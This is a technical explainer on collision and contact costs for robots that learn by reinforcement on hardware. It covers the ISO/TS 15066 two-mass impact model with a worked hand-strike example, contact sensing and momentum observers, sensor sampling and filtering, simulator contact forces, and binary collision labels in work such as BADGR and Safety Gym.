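# Collision and contact costs for robots that learn on physical hardware

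## Rewards, costs and the physics of a collision

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result, and the learning algorithm changes the machine's behaviour to raise the score. During these trials, a physical robot touches things and sometimes hits them. Collision and contact costs are the numbers that enter the score for this contact. Engineers use counts of collisions, counts weighted by speed, and measured or estimated force, energy and power. They apply these costs to accidents and to tasks that require contact, such as wiping a surface or taking an object from someone's hand.

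In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated UR3e, a small industrial arm, to pick up a light object such as a screw from a person's open palm. When they scored the arm only for reaching the object, and not for how hard it touched the hand, it pressed on the simulated hand with more than 50 newtons, their limit for discomfort, in 52% of runs. Adding a term for contact force to the score reduced this to 13%. Doubling that term, and adding terms for smooth motion and for shorter steps near the hand, reduced it to 0.2%. They then ran the real arm in 360 trials with 12 people, using a safety filter that altered any learned command that would take the arm over a kinetic energy limit. The measured forces stayed below 10 newtons.

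### What the learner receives

The robot learns a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. In *ContactRL*, the policy's inputs are the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and its output is a small displacement of the gripper. After each action, the robot receives a single number called a reward. The algorithm looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight.

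A penalty is a negative term inside that sum, so the robot can accept it if success at the task outweighs it. In *ContactRL*, the force term is 50 minus the contact force in newtons, so a 10 N touch earns 40 points and a 60 N touch loses 10. Reaching the object earns 500. The final version doubles the force term, so, ignoring the smaller terms, a touch that reaches the object yields a net gain at any force below 300 N. The arm learned to be gentle because a gentle touch scores higher than a hard one, even though a hard touch can also yield a net gain.

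A constraint cost stays outside the reward. The designer sets a budget d, and the algorithm solves what the field calls a constrained Markov decision process, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) states in its usual form:

maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, subject to: expected sum of cₜ ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards, set just below one. If every contact above 50 N has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run, the policy may make one such contact per hundred runs on average, however well it performs the task.

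It is not settled whether penalties or constraints work better. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents that learn from camera images, includes a test of a cost used as a negative reward at four weights between 0.1 and 2. The results varied widely with the weight. Tuning could reach many different compromises, but it could not make the agent meet a budget fixed in advance. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) gives a general reason to prefer constraints, which is that it is hard to write one reward that balances every goal correctly. Mulkana and colleagues got the opposite result. Their penalised policy succeeded in 87% of simulated runs, against 33% and 56% for two constrained methods. But they tested only one task and compared five sets of weights to get there. Their result therefore conflicts with *HASARD* less than it first seems to, since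 a penalty can do well once someone has found the right weight.

Either way, someone has to decide what the number measures. In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) note that exploratory actions may damage the robot or its surroundings, or injure people nearby. A single collision can cause very different amounts of each kind of harm. An arm that drives its gripper into a steel bench may ruin the force sensor in its wrist without hurting anyone or damaging the bench. If the same arm closes too firmly on an egg, it breaks the egg but does not damage itself. A cost of "one per collision" assigns the same value to both events, and to bruising someone's hand.

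### Force, pressure, impulse and energy

A moving body of mass m and speed v has momentum mv and kinetic energy ½mv². The force between two bodies rises and falls during a contact, and its highest value is the peak force. Contact pressure is force divided by the area over which it acts. A force of 100 N produces a pressure of 2 N/cm² over a 50 cm² pad and 400 N/cm² over a 0.25 cm² corner. Impulse, measured in newton-seconds, is the force summed over the duration of the contact, and it equals the momentum the bodies exchange. A short, hard knock and a long, soft push can have the same impulse. Contact stiffness is the force needed to compress the struck body by a unit of distance, so a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm compresses by 1 mm under 75 N.

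What happens after a robot hits someone depends partly on whether the struck body part can move away. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that share a workspace with people, distinguishes two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, the body part "is not clamped and can recoil or retract" from the robot. In a quasi-static contact, it can be clamped between the robot and something else. These definitions mix how long a contact lasts with whether the body part can move. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) found that the specification's definitions of contact conflict logically, so two assessors can classify the same collision differently. It is clearer to treat duration and freedom to move separately. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection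 Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this by counting the first half second as the dynamic phase and anything longer as quasi-static, and recording separately whether the body part was free. Below, transient contact means a brief impact on a body part that is free to move away, quasi-static contact means slow or sustained pressing, and clamped contact means that the body part is trapped. A clamped contact usually begins with an impact and continues as pressing.

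### How heavy a robot arm is when it hits

An arm does not strike with its whole mass. The base is bolted down, and the joints let the struck link give way, more easily in some directions than in others. The effective mass mᵣ is the mass that the arm presents at one contact point, in one posture, along one direction u:

1/mᵣ = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

J is the Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and M is the arm's inertia matrix. Both change with posture. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left, as the effect of a one-newton push against the arm with its motors idle. Jᵀ converts the push into joint torques, M⁻¹ converts the torques into joint accelerations, J converts those into an acceleration of the contact point, and uᵀ keeps the part along the push. The result is acceleration per newton, and its inverse is a mass.

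ISO/TS 15066 offers a way to estimate effective mass without a model of the arm, by adding the payload to half the total mass of the moving parts. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, object that this estimate ignores the direction of contact and is often much too high. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, also reject it in favour of the formula above. An overestimate only slows the robot down, but an underestimate is more worrying because it makes the speed limit too high. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the ISO/TS 15066 estimate is too low in some postures.

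### Two masses and a spring

The standard model of a collision represents the robot as an effective mass mᵣ, the struck body part as an effective mass mₕ, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. Zanella and colleagues give the full derivation in four steps.

At first touch the robot is faster than the hand, so the spring shortens. It goes on shortening until both masses move at a common speed w. No outside force acts, so momentum stays the same:

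mᵣv = (mᵣ + mₕ)w, which gives w = mᵣv / (mᵣ + mₕ)

At that instant the spring is at its shortest. The kinetic energy missing from the motion is now in the spring, and this is the transferred energy:

E = ½mᵣv² − ½(mᵣ + mₕ)w² = ½μv², where μ = mᵣmₕ / (mᵣ + mₕ)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass of the pair. A spring of stiffness k under a force F holds the energy F²/2k. Setting this equal to ½μv² gives the peak force:

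F = v√(μk)

Turned round, the same equation gives the highest speed at which the force stays within a chosen limit Fₘₐₓ. If Uₘₐₓ = Fₘₐₓ²/2k is the energy in the spring at that limit, then

vₘₐₓ = Fₘₐₓ / √(μk) = √(2Uₘₐₓ/μ)

Zanella and colleagues print the energy form without the factor of two and with the energy outside the square root, so their expression does not have units of speed. Their force form is correct.

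A trapped hand cannot recoil, so the model treats it as infinitely heavy. The reduced mass then equals mᵣ, and all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the flesh.

ISO's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, after which the two bodies move on together. Benzi and colleagues call this highly conservative, since real impacts fall somewhere between sticking and bouncing. Zanella and colleagues reply that the assumption does not affect the peak force, and they seem to be right. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, and at that moment both bodies move at the same speed whether or not they later bounce apart.

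### A 3 kg arm and a hand

In this example, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg strikes a hand at 0.5 m/s. That mass is at the light end of the 3 to 9 kg range that Kirschner, Yang and colleagues use to represent typical lightweight robots. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 body table, which lists an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) for the hand.

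For a free hand, the reduced mass is 3 × 0.6 / 3.6 = 0.5 kg, and the peak force is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 75,000), or about 97 N. For a clamped hand, the reduced mass is the full 3 kg, and the peak force is about 237 N. Compression and rebound together take half an oscillation cycle, so the contact lasts π√(μ/k) and the force peaks halfway through.

| | Free hand | Clamped hand |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's kinetic energy | 0.375 J | 0.375 J |
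| Transferred energy | 0.0625 J | 0.375 J |
| Peak force | 97 N | 237 N |
| Compression at the peak | 1.3 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Impulse up to the peak | 0.25 N·s | 1.5 N·s |
| Time from touch to peak | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| Whole contact, with full rebound | 8 ms | 20 ms |

A cost based on the robot's speed or kinetic energy is the same for these two events. A cost based on peak force is about two and a half times as high for the clamped one, and a cost based on transferred energy or on impulse is six times as high.

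The example also shows that the estimate of effective mass matters a great deal for a clamped hand but hardly at all for a free one. Zanella and colleagues use the half-mass shortcut to calculate 5.5 kg for a Franka arm, a common research robot. Using that value instead of 3 kg raises the free hand's peak force only from 97 to 101 N, and even an infinitely heavy robot at the same speed would not exceed 106 N, because the hand is so light that it is quickly pushed away. A clamped hand cannot move away, so its peak rises from 237 to 322 N.

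The mass of a free hand is the doubtful number. The 0.6 kg figure applies only if the hand moves and the forearm does not. Adding the 2 kg that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to the lower arm raises the peak force to about 160 N. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) combines the hand's stiffness with 5.6 kg, the mass of an average arm, which gives 191 N in this example. A designer's assumption about how much of the arm moves with a free hand can therefore double the predicted force.

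ISO/TS 15066 also has a weakness in how it applies the model to clamped body parts. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification keeps the same masses for a trapped body part and lowers the permitted force, to half the transient value for most of the body. But clamping multiplies the peak force by √(1 + mᵣ/mₕ), which is 2.4 in the example and 4 for a robot of 9 kg, so halving the limit is not enough. The permitted force for sustained pressing on a hand is 140 N, based on pain studies. With the free hand's mass in the formula, that limit allows a speed of 0.72 m/s, at which the clamped formula gives 343 N. Keeping the force on a clamped hand to 140 N would require a speed of 0.3 m/s or less. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by treating a constrained body part as immovable, which is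 the safer reading.

### What the model leaves out

Measured forces do not match the formula closely. Rustler and colleagues drove a larger arm, a UR10e, into a force-measuring device fixed to a table, 60 times at 0.4 m/s. The formula predicted 175 N. The device recorded 98 N on average, or roughly 117 N after correcting for a layer of foam they had to put on top. They take this as a sign that the formula overestimates the force, and on average it did. But the corrected readings had a standard deviation of 53 N, so if they were normally distributed, about one impact in seven exceeded the prediction. Some of the scatter came from the device, which is sensitive to off-centre hits.

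Part of the mismatch comes from damping. Flesh, foam and rubber resist being squeezed quickly as well as deeply, and they turn some of the energy into heat before the force peaks. Light damping lowers the peak, but very heavy damping raises it, because a damper pushes back hardest at first touch, when the speed is greatest. A soft cover on the robot can also reduce the force by storing energy that would otherwise go into the hand. In the collisions that Svarny and colleagues measured, a padded skin cut the force of transient impacts by about 40%.

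The formula does not include contact area, so the model gives 97 N for both a rounded housing and the corner of a bracket. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, describes (2019) a permissible force that at first rises linearly from zero with contact area, because pressure sets the limit on small areas. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues swung metal shapes into pig feet, as stand-ins for hands, over the same range of masses and speeds. With the lighter of their two arm weights, a wedge cut the skin in 20% of impacts and a pointed tetrahedron in 54%, a difference in risk that a learner cannot detect if it receives only a force in newtons.

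The model also has only one spring, so it can represent only one point of contact. A forearm that a robot sweeps against a table edge touches both the robot and the table, and a gripper may strike with two fingers at once. Rustler and colleagues assume a single contact at a time but say that nobody can guarantee it. Zanella and colleagues want future models to represent the person's chain of bones and joints and the robot's chain of links, so that several contacts can share and transmit the energy.

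The model's most serious omission is the motors. It treats the robot as a coasting body with only the momentum it had on arrival. A real arm has a controller that drives it toward a target and may push harder when a hand slows it down. Svarny and colleagues summed the measured force over time up to its peak and divided by the speed before impact, which gives the mass a coasting body would have needed to deliver the same impulse. For the UR10e at low speeds, this was about 60 kg, compared with 12.5 kg from the effective-mass formula. They suggest that the robot's dynamics and its controller account for the gap. After a clamped impact, the UR10e generally bounced back, while a heavy industrial arm, a KUKA Cybertech, kept pressing against the measuring device.

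Once the motors are pushing against a trapped hand, the force no longer depends on how fast the robot was moving. The least restrictive safety preset on the UR10e allows a tool force of 250 N, more than the 237 N impact in the example, and that force can last far longer than 20 ms. Stopping the arm helps with this sustained force, but Thumm and colleagues note that robots that halt on detecting contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak by much. Rustler and colleagues measured a median of 0.22 seconds from detected contact to standstill, about fifty times as long as the free hand in the example takes to reach its peak force.

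## How a robot detects and measures contact

A cost can depend only on contacts that the robot's sensors detect, and few sensors measure contact force directly. Most measure something related to it, such as a jolt, the torque at a joint or the air pressure in a pad. Software converts the reading into a collision flag or an estimate of the force in newtons.

### Switches, motion sensors and range sensors

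The simplest contact sensor is a bumper switch, a plate on the robot's edge that closes an electrical circuit when something pushes it in. The switch is only ever open or closed, so a light touch and a crash produce the same signal. It misses anything that strikes the robot above or beside the plate, and a jolt from rough ground can close it when nothing is there.

An accelerometer measures acceleration and a gyroscope measures rotation. The two usually share a chip called an inertial measurement unit (IMU). A collision makes their readings spike, but so does a pothole or a jerky command from a policy early in training. An IMU also misses slow pressing, since a robot that leans steadily on a trapped hand does not accelerate. Small offsets in the readings add to the error. Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, simulated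 a cheap IMU with an offset of up to 0.04 g. On a 3 kg mass, the largest offset would look like a constant push of about 1.2 N.

Range sensors measure the distance to nearby surfaces with light or sound. Some designers count a collision whenever that distance falls below a threshold, which lets a robot learn from near misses without any impact. BADGR, a wheeled robot that learned to drive outdoors, used this method in urban areas. But range sensors don't measure force, tall grass can register as a collision, and a laser that scans a single horizontal plane misses kerbs below it. The method also fails for tasks that require contact, such as wiping a table, because it would count the intended contact as a collision.

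### Force and torque sensors in the arm

A force-torque sensor usually sits in the wrist, between the arm's last joint and the gripper, and measures force along three axes and torque about them. It detects only the load that passes through the wrist. If the arm's elbow hits someone, the force travels through the upper arm and shoulder to the base, so the sensor registers at most a brief shake as the impact jerks the gripper.

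The wrist sensor also carries the gripper. With a 1.5 kg gripper hanging from it, it reads about 15 N before the robot has touched anything. Turning the gripper upside down reverses the sign, which is a change of 30 N, and accelerating it at 10 m/s² adds another 15 N. Software has to remove both effects:

contact force = sensor reading − weight of the tool + mass of the tool × its acceleration

All the terms are vectors, and the reading is the force that the tool exerts on the sensor. The last term is easy to neglect in slow work but matters in an impact. Suppose that 1 kg of the 3 kg arm in the hand example lies beyond the sensor. Slowing that kilogram takes a third of the contact force, so the sensor reads 65 N while the hand receives 97 N.

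Sliding contact can cause false detections. In *No Need to Look!* (2025), a robot searched a table for objects by touch. Long straight movements along the table set off false detections, so the researchers had to make the robot's force-torque sensor less sensitive.

Joint torque sensors measure how far a metal part in each joint twists under load. Together they cover most of the arm, but unevenly. A contact loads only the joints between itself and the base, so a blow near the base loads few joints, and a push aimed straight at a joint's axis produces no torque at that joint. In *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, Grinberg and Ding (2025) identify the struck link from which joints are loaded. They take it to be the link moved by the outermost joint with an unexplained torque.

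Even in a flat, two-joint arm, two torque readings cannot determine the three unknowns of a contact (the two components of the force and its position along the link). Grinberg and Ding added a force-torque sensor at the base to provide the missing equations. On a two-joint test arm, their force errors stayed below 0.2 N and their position errors below a centimetre. Errors would probably be larger in an impact, because their simulated pushes were only 5 and 7 N and the base-sensor calculation ignores joint acceleration, which is small in a gentle push but large in a collision.

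### Inferring force from the motors

Many arms have no torque sensors, so software estimates torque from motor current. The current indicates the torque at the gearbox's input, but the torque at the output can differ considerably. Grinberg and Ding attribute the difference to friction, play between the gear teeth, hysteresis and torque ripple. They consider current good enough for motors with a low gear ratio. In a high-ratio gearbox, friction can hold the joint against a light push, so the current barely changes.

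A momentum observer is a program that compares the motion the motors should have produced with the motion that occurred. For example, if a motor applies 6 N·m to a joint for 10 ms, the joint's angular momentum should rise by 0.06 N·m·s. If the measured change in speed, multiplied by the joint's rotational inertia of 2 kg·m², gives a rise of only 0.02 N·m·s, something outside the robot has removed 0.04 N·m·s by applying an opposing torque of 4 N·m over those 10 ms. If the contact is half a metre from the joint, the force is 8 N.

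For a whole arm, the calculation starts from the equation of motion

M q̈ + C q̇ + g + f = τₘ + τₑₓₜ

where q contains the joint angles, M is the inertia matrix, C q̇ collects the effects of rotation such as centrifugal force, g is the gravity torque, f is friction, τₘ is the motor torque and τₑₓₜ is the torque from outside. One could solve this for τₑₓₜ directly, but that requires the joint acceleration q̈, and differentiating noisy angle readings twice gives a very poor estimate of it. The observer uses the momentum p = M q̇ instead, which needs only speeds. Because M changes with posture at the rate C + Cᵀ, the momentum changes at the rate

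ṗ = τₘ + Cᵀq̇ − g − f + τₑₓₜ

Every term except the last comes from a sensor or from the robot model. The observer adds up the known terms over time, compares the sum with the actual momentum, and multiplies the difference by a gain K:

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τₘ + Cᵀq̇ − g − f + r) ds ]

Differentiating this gives ṙ = K(τₑₓₜ − r), so the estimate r moves toward the true outside torque and closes about 63% of the gap in a time 1/K. Converting r into a contact force also requires the location of the contact, because a small force far out on a link can produce the same torques as a larger force nearer the joint.

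Any error in the model goes directly into the estimate r. If a joint has 2 N·m more friction than the model assumes, r settles at a false outside torque of 2 N·m, equivalent to a force of 4 N applied half a metre from the joint. This error looks like a collision because friction and obstacles both oppose motion. A wrong payload mass has a similar effect through the gravity term. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) treats the estimated force as the sum of a collision force and all other disturbances, which further processing must separate. Joint torque sensors measure after the gears, so gearbox friction no longer affects the estimate, but the rest of the model still has to be right.

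Mohammad and colleagues measured how fast an observer detects contact on a planar parallel robot, in which three legs move one platform. They drove the robot into a fixed obstacle and set the alarm threshold at twice the largest false force the observer had produced in free motion. With a gain of 135 per second and a threshold of 29 N, the observer detected impacts in 6 to 25 ms and a clamping contact in 47 ms. Measuring acceleration with an IMU and solving the equation of motion directly reduced these times to 3 to 17 ms for impacts and 39 ms for clamping. Their robot needed only one IMU, while an ordinary arm usually needs about one per link.

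These are good results, but most are still slower than the 4 ms the hand strike takes to reach its peak. Faster detection therefore helps mainly with the pressing that follows. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, designs its robot's reactions for this phase. Learning tolerates delay better, because if the delay is known, a program can match a late reading to the action that caused it.

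Contact is harder to estimate on walking robots. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SixthSense* that a humanoid has no fixed base, that its feet carry large and changing forces, and that different contacts can produce almost the same joint signals. They trained a neural network to estimate contacts from the past second of motion. Each estimate takes about 50 ms to compute. The network detects contact in its newest frame, but its force values describe a moment half a second earlier, so a robot that acts 20 times a second would receive them ten actions late. The simulated training contacts were pushes lasting between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds, so the network did not train on anything as short as an 8 ms blow.

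### Fingertips and skin

Fingertip sensors measure pressure or deformation where a gripper makes contact. They can register forces far smaller than those an observer can distinguish from friction, but they miss contact elsewhere on the robot. They also respond when one finger presses on the other or when the robot grasps the intended object, so a collision cost needs a rule to distinguish wanted from unwanted contact. The survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) adds that touch signals may be noisy while the hand moves through free space.

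Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, found touch and force sensors difficult to calibrate and reduced both to yes-or-no signals. Their arm, which learned to push a wooden block, received a small reward when a fingertip registered at least 0.1 N and a small penalty when the force-torque sensor registered 50 N or more. The camera's estimate of the block's position sometimes jumped by more than 2 cm, and the program could treat the jump as an error if the fingertip sensor detected no contact.

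Robot skin extends this kind of sensing to the whole arm. One commercial version, AIRSKIN, consists of airtight pads with a soft structure inside, and a touch squeezes the pad and raises its air pressure. Svarny and colleagues give the price of AIRSKIN as 9,000 to 16,000 euros per robot. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), ten pads cover a UR10e arm, and the robot's software reads them at about 25 Hz. The readings show which pad was touched and how much its pressure changed, but not where on the pad the touch was. Two contacts on one pad register as one, and a hard press with a fingertip gives the same reading as a light press with a palm if both displace the same amount of air. A pad can also be triggered without a collision, for example when the robot's own cable squeezes it.

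Readings from a robot's skin must be converted into newtons. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a calibration in which the robot hit a force-measuring device three times per type of impact while the skin's air pressures were recorded. The calibration used the hand and lower arm, and the resulting thresholds made the upper arm less sensitive, so a newton value from one pad does not necessarily hold for another. According to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), the humanoid Gene.01 has a more elaborate skin that senses force, pressure, temperature and approaching objects before they touch it. Shipyard trials are planned for early 2027.

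### Reading an 8 ms impact

Even a perfect force sensor can miss a short impact if the program reads it too rarely. In the free-hand example, the force rises from zero to 97 N and falls back to zero in 8 ms, following half a sine wave. The table shows what a program records when its readings are timed randomly relative to the impact.

| Reading rate | Time between readings | Impacts with a reading during contact | Highest reading | Impacts recorded above 50 N |
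|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 50 ms | 16% | 0 to 97 N | 11% |
| 125 Hz | 8 ms | All | Almost 0 to 97 N | 66% |
| 1 kHz | 1 ms | All | 95 to 97 N | All |

A policy that acts 20 times a second and reads its force sensor once per action therefore misses five out of six blows this short. Tactile skin read 25 times a second would miss four out of five, though a soft pad makes detection more likely by lengthening the contact. The simple remedy is to have the robot's fast control loop read the sensor and pass the policy the highest value since its last action.

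Without this remedy, a penalty proportional to force does not penalise peak force. Over many impacts, the average of randomly timed readings is proportional to the impulse, the area under the force curve. The clamped strike is therefore penalised, on average, six times as much as the free one, not 2.4 times. A designer might prefer that, but it is not what the reward formula appears to specify.

Low-pass filters introduce a different error by lowering short peaks. They smooth out noise by making the output follow the input gradually. A simple filter with a 20 Hz cut-off reduces the 97 N peak to 41 N. Reading the filtered signal at 125 Hz gives a highest value between about 24 and 41 N, which is steadier than before but never reaches a 50 N limit. Multiplying by a constant does not correct this, because the loss depends on how long the impact lasts. The same filter reduces the longer clamped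 strike only from 237 to 164 N, so the clamped strike appears four times as hard as the free one. Filtering preserves the area under the force curve, so impulse is again the more robust measure.

The momentum observer is itself a filter of this kind, with a cut-off of K/2π. Feeding the free-hand pulse through the gains that Mohammad and colleagues tested, and comparing the result with the threshold they needed at each gain, gives this picture:

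| Gain K (per second) | Cut-off | Highest estimate of the 97 N pulse | Threshold on their robot | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 Hz | 9 N | 13 N | No |
| 100 | 16 Hz | 35 N | 22 N | Yes |
| 135 | 21 Hz | 43 N | 29 N | Yes |
| 200 | 32 Hz | 55 N | 43 N | Yes |
| 500 | 80 Hz | 79 N | 108 N | No |

A low observer gain smooths out the collision signal. A higher gain tracks it better but also amplifies noise, so the detection threshold has to rise faster than the estimate improves. These thresholds come from one robot and would differ on another, but the same tradeoff appeared in the experiments. At a gain of 500, the observer detected the collision with the platform but missed the clamping and both collisions with the legs.

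### Instruments that stand in for a body part

Because the robot's own sensors have these errors, engineers check contact forces with an external instrument. In this instrument, a spring reproduces the stiffness of the body part, a soft cover imitates the flesh, a force sensor records the load, and a film or a grid of small sensors records how the pressure spreads. The device used to calibrate the skin described above measures 20 to 500 N, so it cannot check contact below 20 N. An earlier American test method from the Robotic Industries Association (RIA, 2018) specified damping and stiffness separately for each body region.

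The current international method is ISO/PAS 5672, which ISO (2023) published to support its limits for robots working near people. It separates pinching and crushing from impact, and gives two ways to test an impact. The tester can mount the instrument so that it moves when struck, or fix it in place and convert the reading. In the two-mass model, the conversion divides the reading by the clamping factor of 2.4, so 237 N on a fixed device becomes 97 N on a free hand. This conversion uses the same doubtful value for the mass of a free hand as the force formula.

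The specification covers robots in professional use and excludes consumer and medical robots, though testers may apply its methods to them. It also excludes friction and shearing, so a tool that scrapes skin can pass. As of June 2026, ISO still listed the document as current, with no successor. A separate project, ISO 15066-1, will revise the biomechanical limits. That project began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

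Test results are valid only for the complete setup tested. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes testing the robot, tool and workpiece together, since a sharp workpiece can make a harmless arm dangerous. For clamping, the tester deliberately causes a crush with the real robot, following *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)*, a protocol from the European robot safety project COVR. These tests work well for a robot that repeats one programmed motion, but a learning robot's motion changes with every update. A test can still calibrate the learning robot's sensors or check a speed limit that the policy cannot override, but it cannot certify the policy's next version.

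### Newtons in a simulator

Many robots learn in simulation first, where a program can read contact force without a sensor. The physics engine calculates that force to keep objects from passing through each other, and the result depends on settings that designers often choose for speed or stability.

Some engines treat contact as rigid. At each time step, the solver finds the impulse that stops the objects from moving into each other, and dividing this impulse by the length of the step gives a force. In the free-hand example, bringing the arm and the hand to a common speed takes 0.25 N·s. If the engine does this in one step, the calculated force is 250 N with a step of 1 ms, 50 N with 5 ms and 25 N with 10 ms, even though the collision is the same. None of these values matches the 97 N from the spring model.

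Other engines let objects overlap slightly and push them apart with a spring. The peak force then grows with the square root of the assumed stiffness. Raising the hand's stiffness from 75 to 1,000 N/mm, which someone might plausibly do to make objects look solid, raises the peak from 97 to 354 N. The calculated force still depends on the time step. At 0.5 m/s and 10 ms per step, the arm can sink 5 mm into the hand before the engine detects the contact, which at 75 N/mm gives 375 N. When a flat gripper rests on a table at several points, the individual contact forces are also uncertain, because the solver can divide the load among the points in many ways that give the same total. A cost based on the largest single contact force can therefore change even if the motion stays the same.

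Reducing force to a yes-or-no signal, as Lin and colleagues did, helps only with contacts whose force is far from the threshold. A 50 N threshold, for example, would register the rigid hand strike at a 1 ms step but not at 10 ms. Lin and colleagues' pushing policies succeeded far less often on the real arm than in simulation, with or without force sensing, although force sensing improved the results in both settings. They ran only ten real trials per strategy, and camera errors also contributed to the gap, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of simulated contact.

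In simulation, the IMU method of Mohammad and colleagues detected a platform collision in 1 ms with a threshold of 7.5 N. On the real robot, errors in the dynamics model forced the threshold up to 29 N, and detection took 3 ms. A policy trained with the simulated detector would have been penalized for 20 N contacts that the real detector misses. The definition of contact can also change between simulation and hardware. In *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026), a robot hand's contact flag combines a momentum observer with the physics engine's contact signal in simulation and with touch sensors on hardware.

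A force penalty is more likely to mean the same thing in simulation and on hardware if the designer first compares the same strike in both. On hardware, the robot hits an external instrument. In simulation, it hits a model of that instrument, and the program reads the force at the same rate and through the same filter. The designer then adjusts the stiffness, damping and time step until the two records agree. Matching the stiffness alone is not enough. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that predicting the load from a particular robot requires modeling its mechanics, the developing contact and the controller together. Learning changes the controller by changing the policy, so the designer should check the agreement again after training.

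## Counting collisions and weighting them by speed

The simplest collision signal is 1 if the robot hit something during a time step and 0 if it did not. A bumper switch or a threshold on a motion sensor can supply it, with no need to convert readings into newtons. Engineers use this signal as a label for training a network to predict collisions and as a cost for the learning algorithm to keep low.

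### Collisions as labels

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, flew a small hobby drone into things 11,500 times in 20 indoor spaces, over 40 hours of flight. Each time, the drone flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point. Its accelerometer recorded the moment of impact. A program labelled the camera images from the start of each flight as safe for flying forward and those from the end as unsafe, and ignored the rest. A neural network learned to tell the two apart from a single image. To steer, the drone ran the network on the left part, the whole and the right part of its current image, and turned toward the side that looked safer.

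The drone made five flights in each of six test spaces, two of which it had seen in training. It averaged between 22 and 115 metres before a collision, depending on the space. A drone that steered by depth estimated from its camera image managed 3 to 26 metres. Human pilots who saw only the camera image flew further than the trained drone in four of the six spaces.

The accelerometer also registers roughly how hard each impact is, but the labels were based only on when it happened. This was reasonable because the drone's protective hull was cheap to replace, and Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of a catastrophic failure negligible. In their data, a label of 1 means "too close to an obstacle" and does not measure harm.

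The wheeled robot in *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) weighed 17 kg, so its collisions mattered more. It drove semi-randomly for 34 hours in urban areas and 8 hours off-road. In urban areas, the program counted the near misses described earlier as collisions, which spared property from real impacts. Off-road, it used the motion sensor to detect when something had stopped the robot. A collision label of 1 could therefore mean a near miss or a jammed robot, depending on where the data was collected.

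From these labels, a network learned to predict collisions, bumpiness and position for a planned sequence of actions. The robot chose the sequence with the lowest total cost, where each future step cost

p + α₁[(1 − p)a + p] + α₂[(1 − p)b + p]

Here p is the predicted collision, a is how far the robot would be heading away from its goal, and b is the predicted bumpiness. All three lie between 0 and 1. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the importance of direction and smoothness. If the network predicts a certain collision, the cost of the step is 1 + α₁ + α₂. Without a collision, the cost is at most α₁ + α₂, so a collision always has the highest cost. The formula does not include speed, so a collision at walking pace has the same cost as one at a crawl.

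BADGR reached its goal in all 25 urban trials. In a new area, it first collided in every trial, but after three more hours of data collection there it succeeded in every trial. Binary labels were evidently enough to teach it what to avoid.

Collisions can also teach a robot to estimate its distance from obstacles. In *Collision Replay*, Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey (2021) had a simulated robot move at random, then labelled each position on its path with the number of steps left before it collided. A network trained on these labels could estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle in buildings it had never seen. The researchers suggest that where real collisions are unsafe, coming within about 10 cm of an obstacle could count as a collision. A near miss locates an obstacle almost as well as a crash does, so labels used for this purpose can leave out force with little loss.

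### Collisions as costs

Unlike a label, a cost has to distinguish worse outcomes from better ones so that the robot can learn from it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) made the binary signal a common cost in research on constrained learning. In its simulated tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding fixed pillars, fragile vases, moving objects called gremlins, and forbidden areas on the floor. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set the default cost to 1 for any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, and their experiments combined all the hazards into one such signal.

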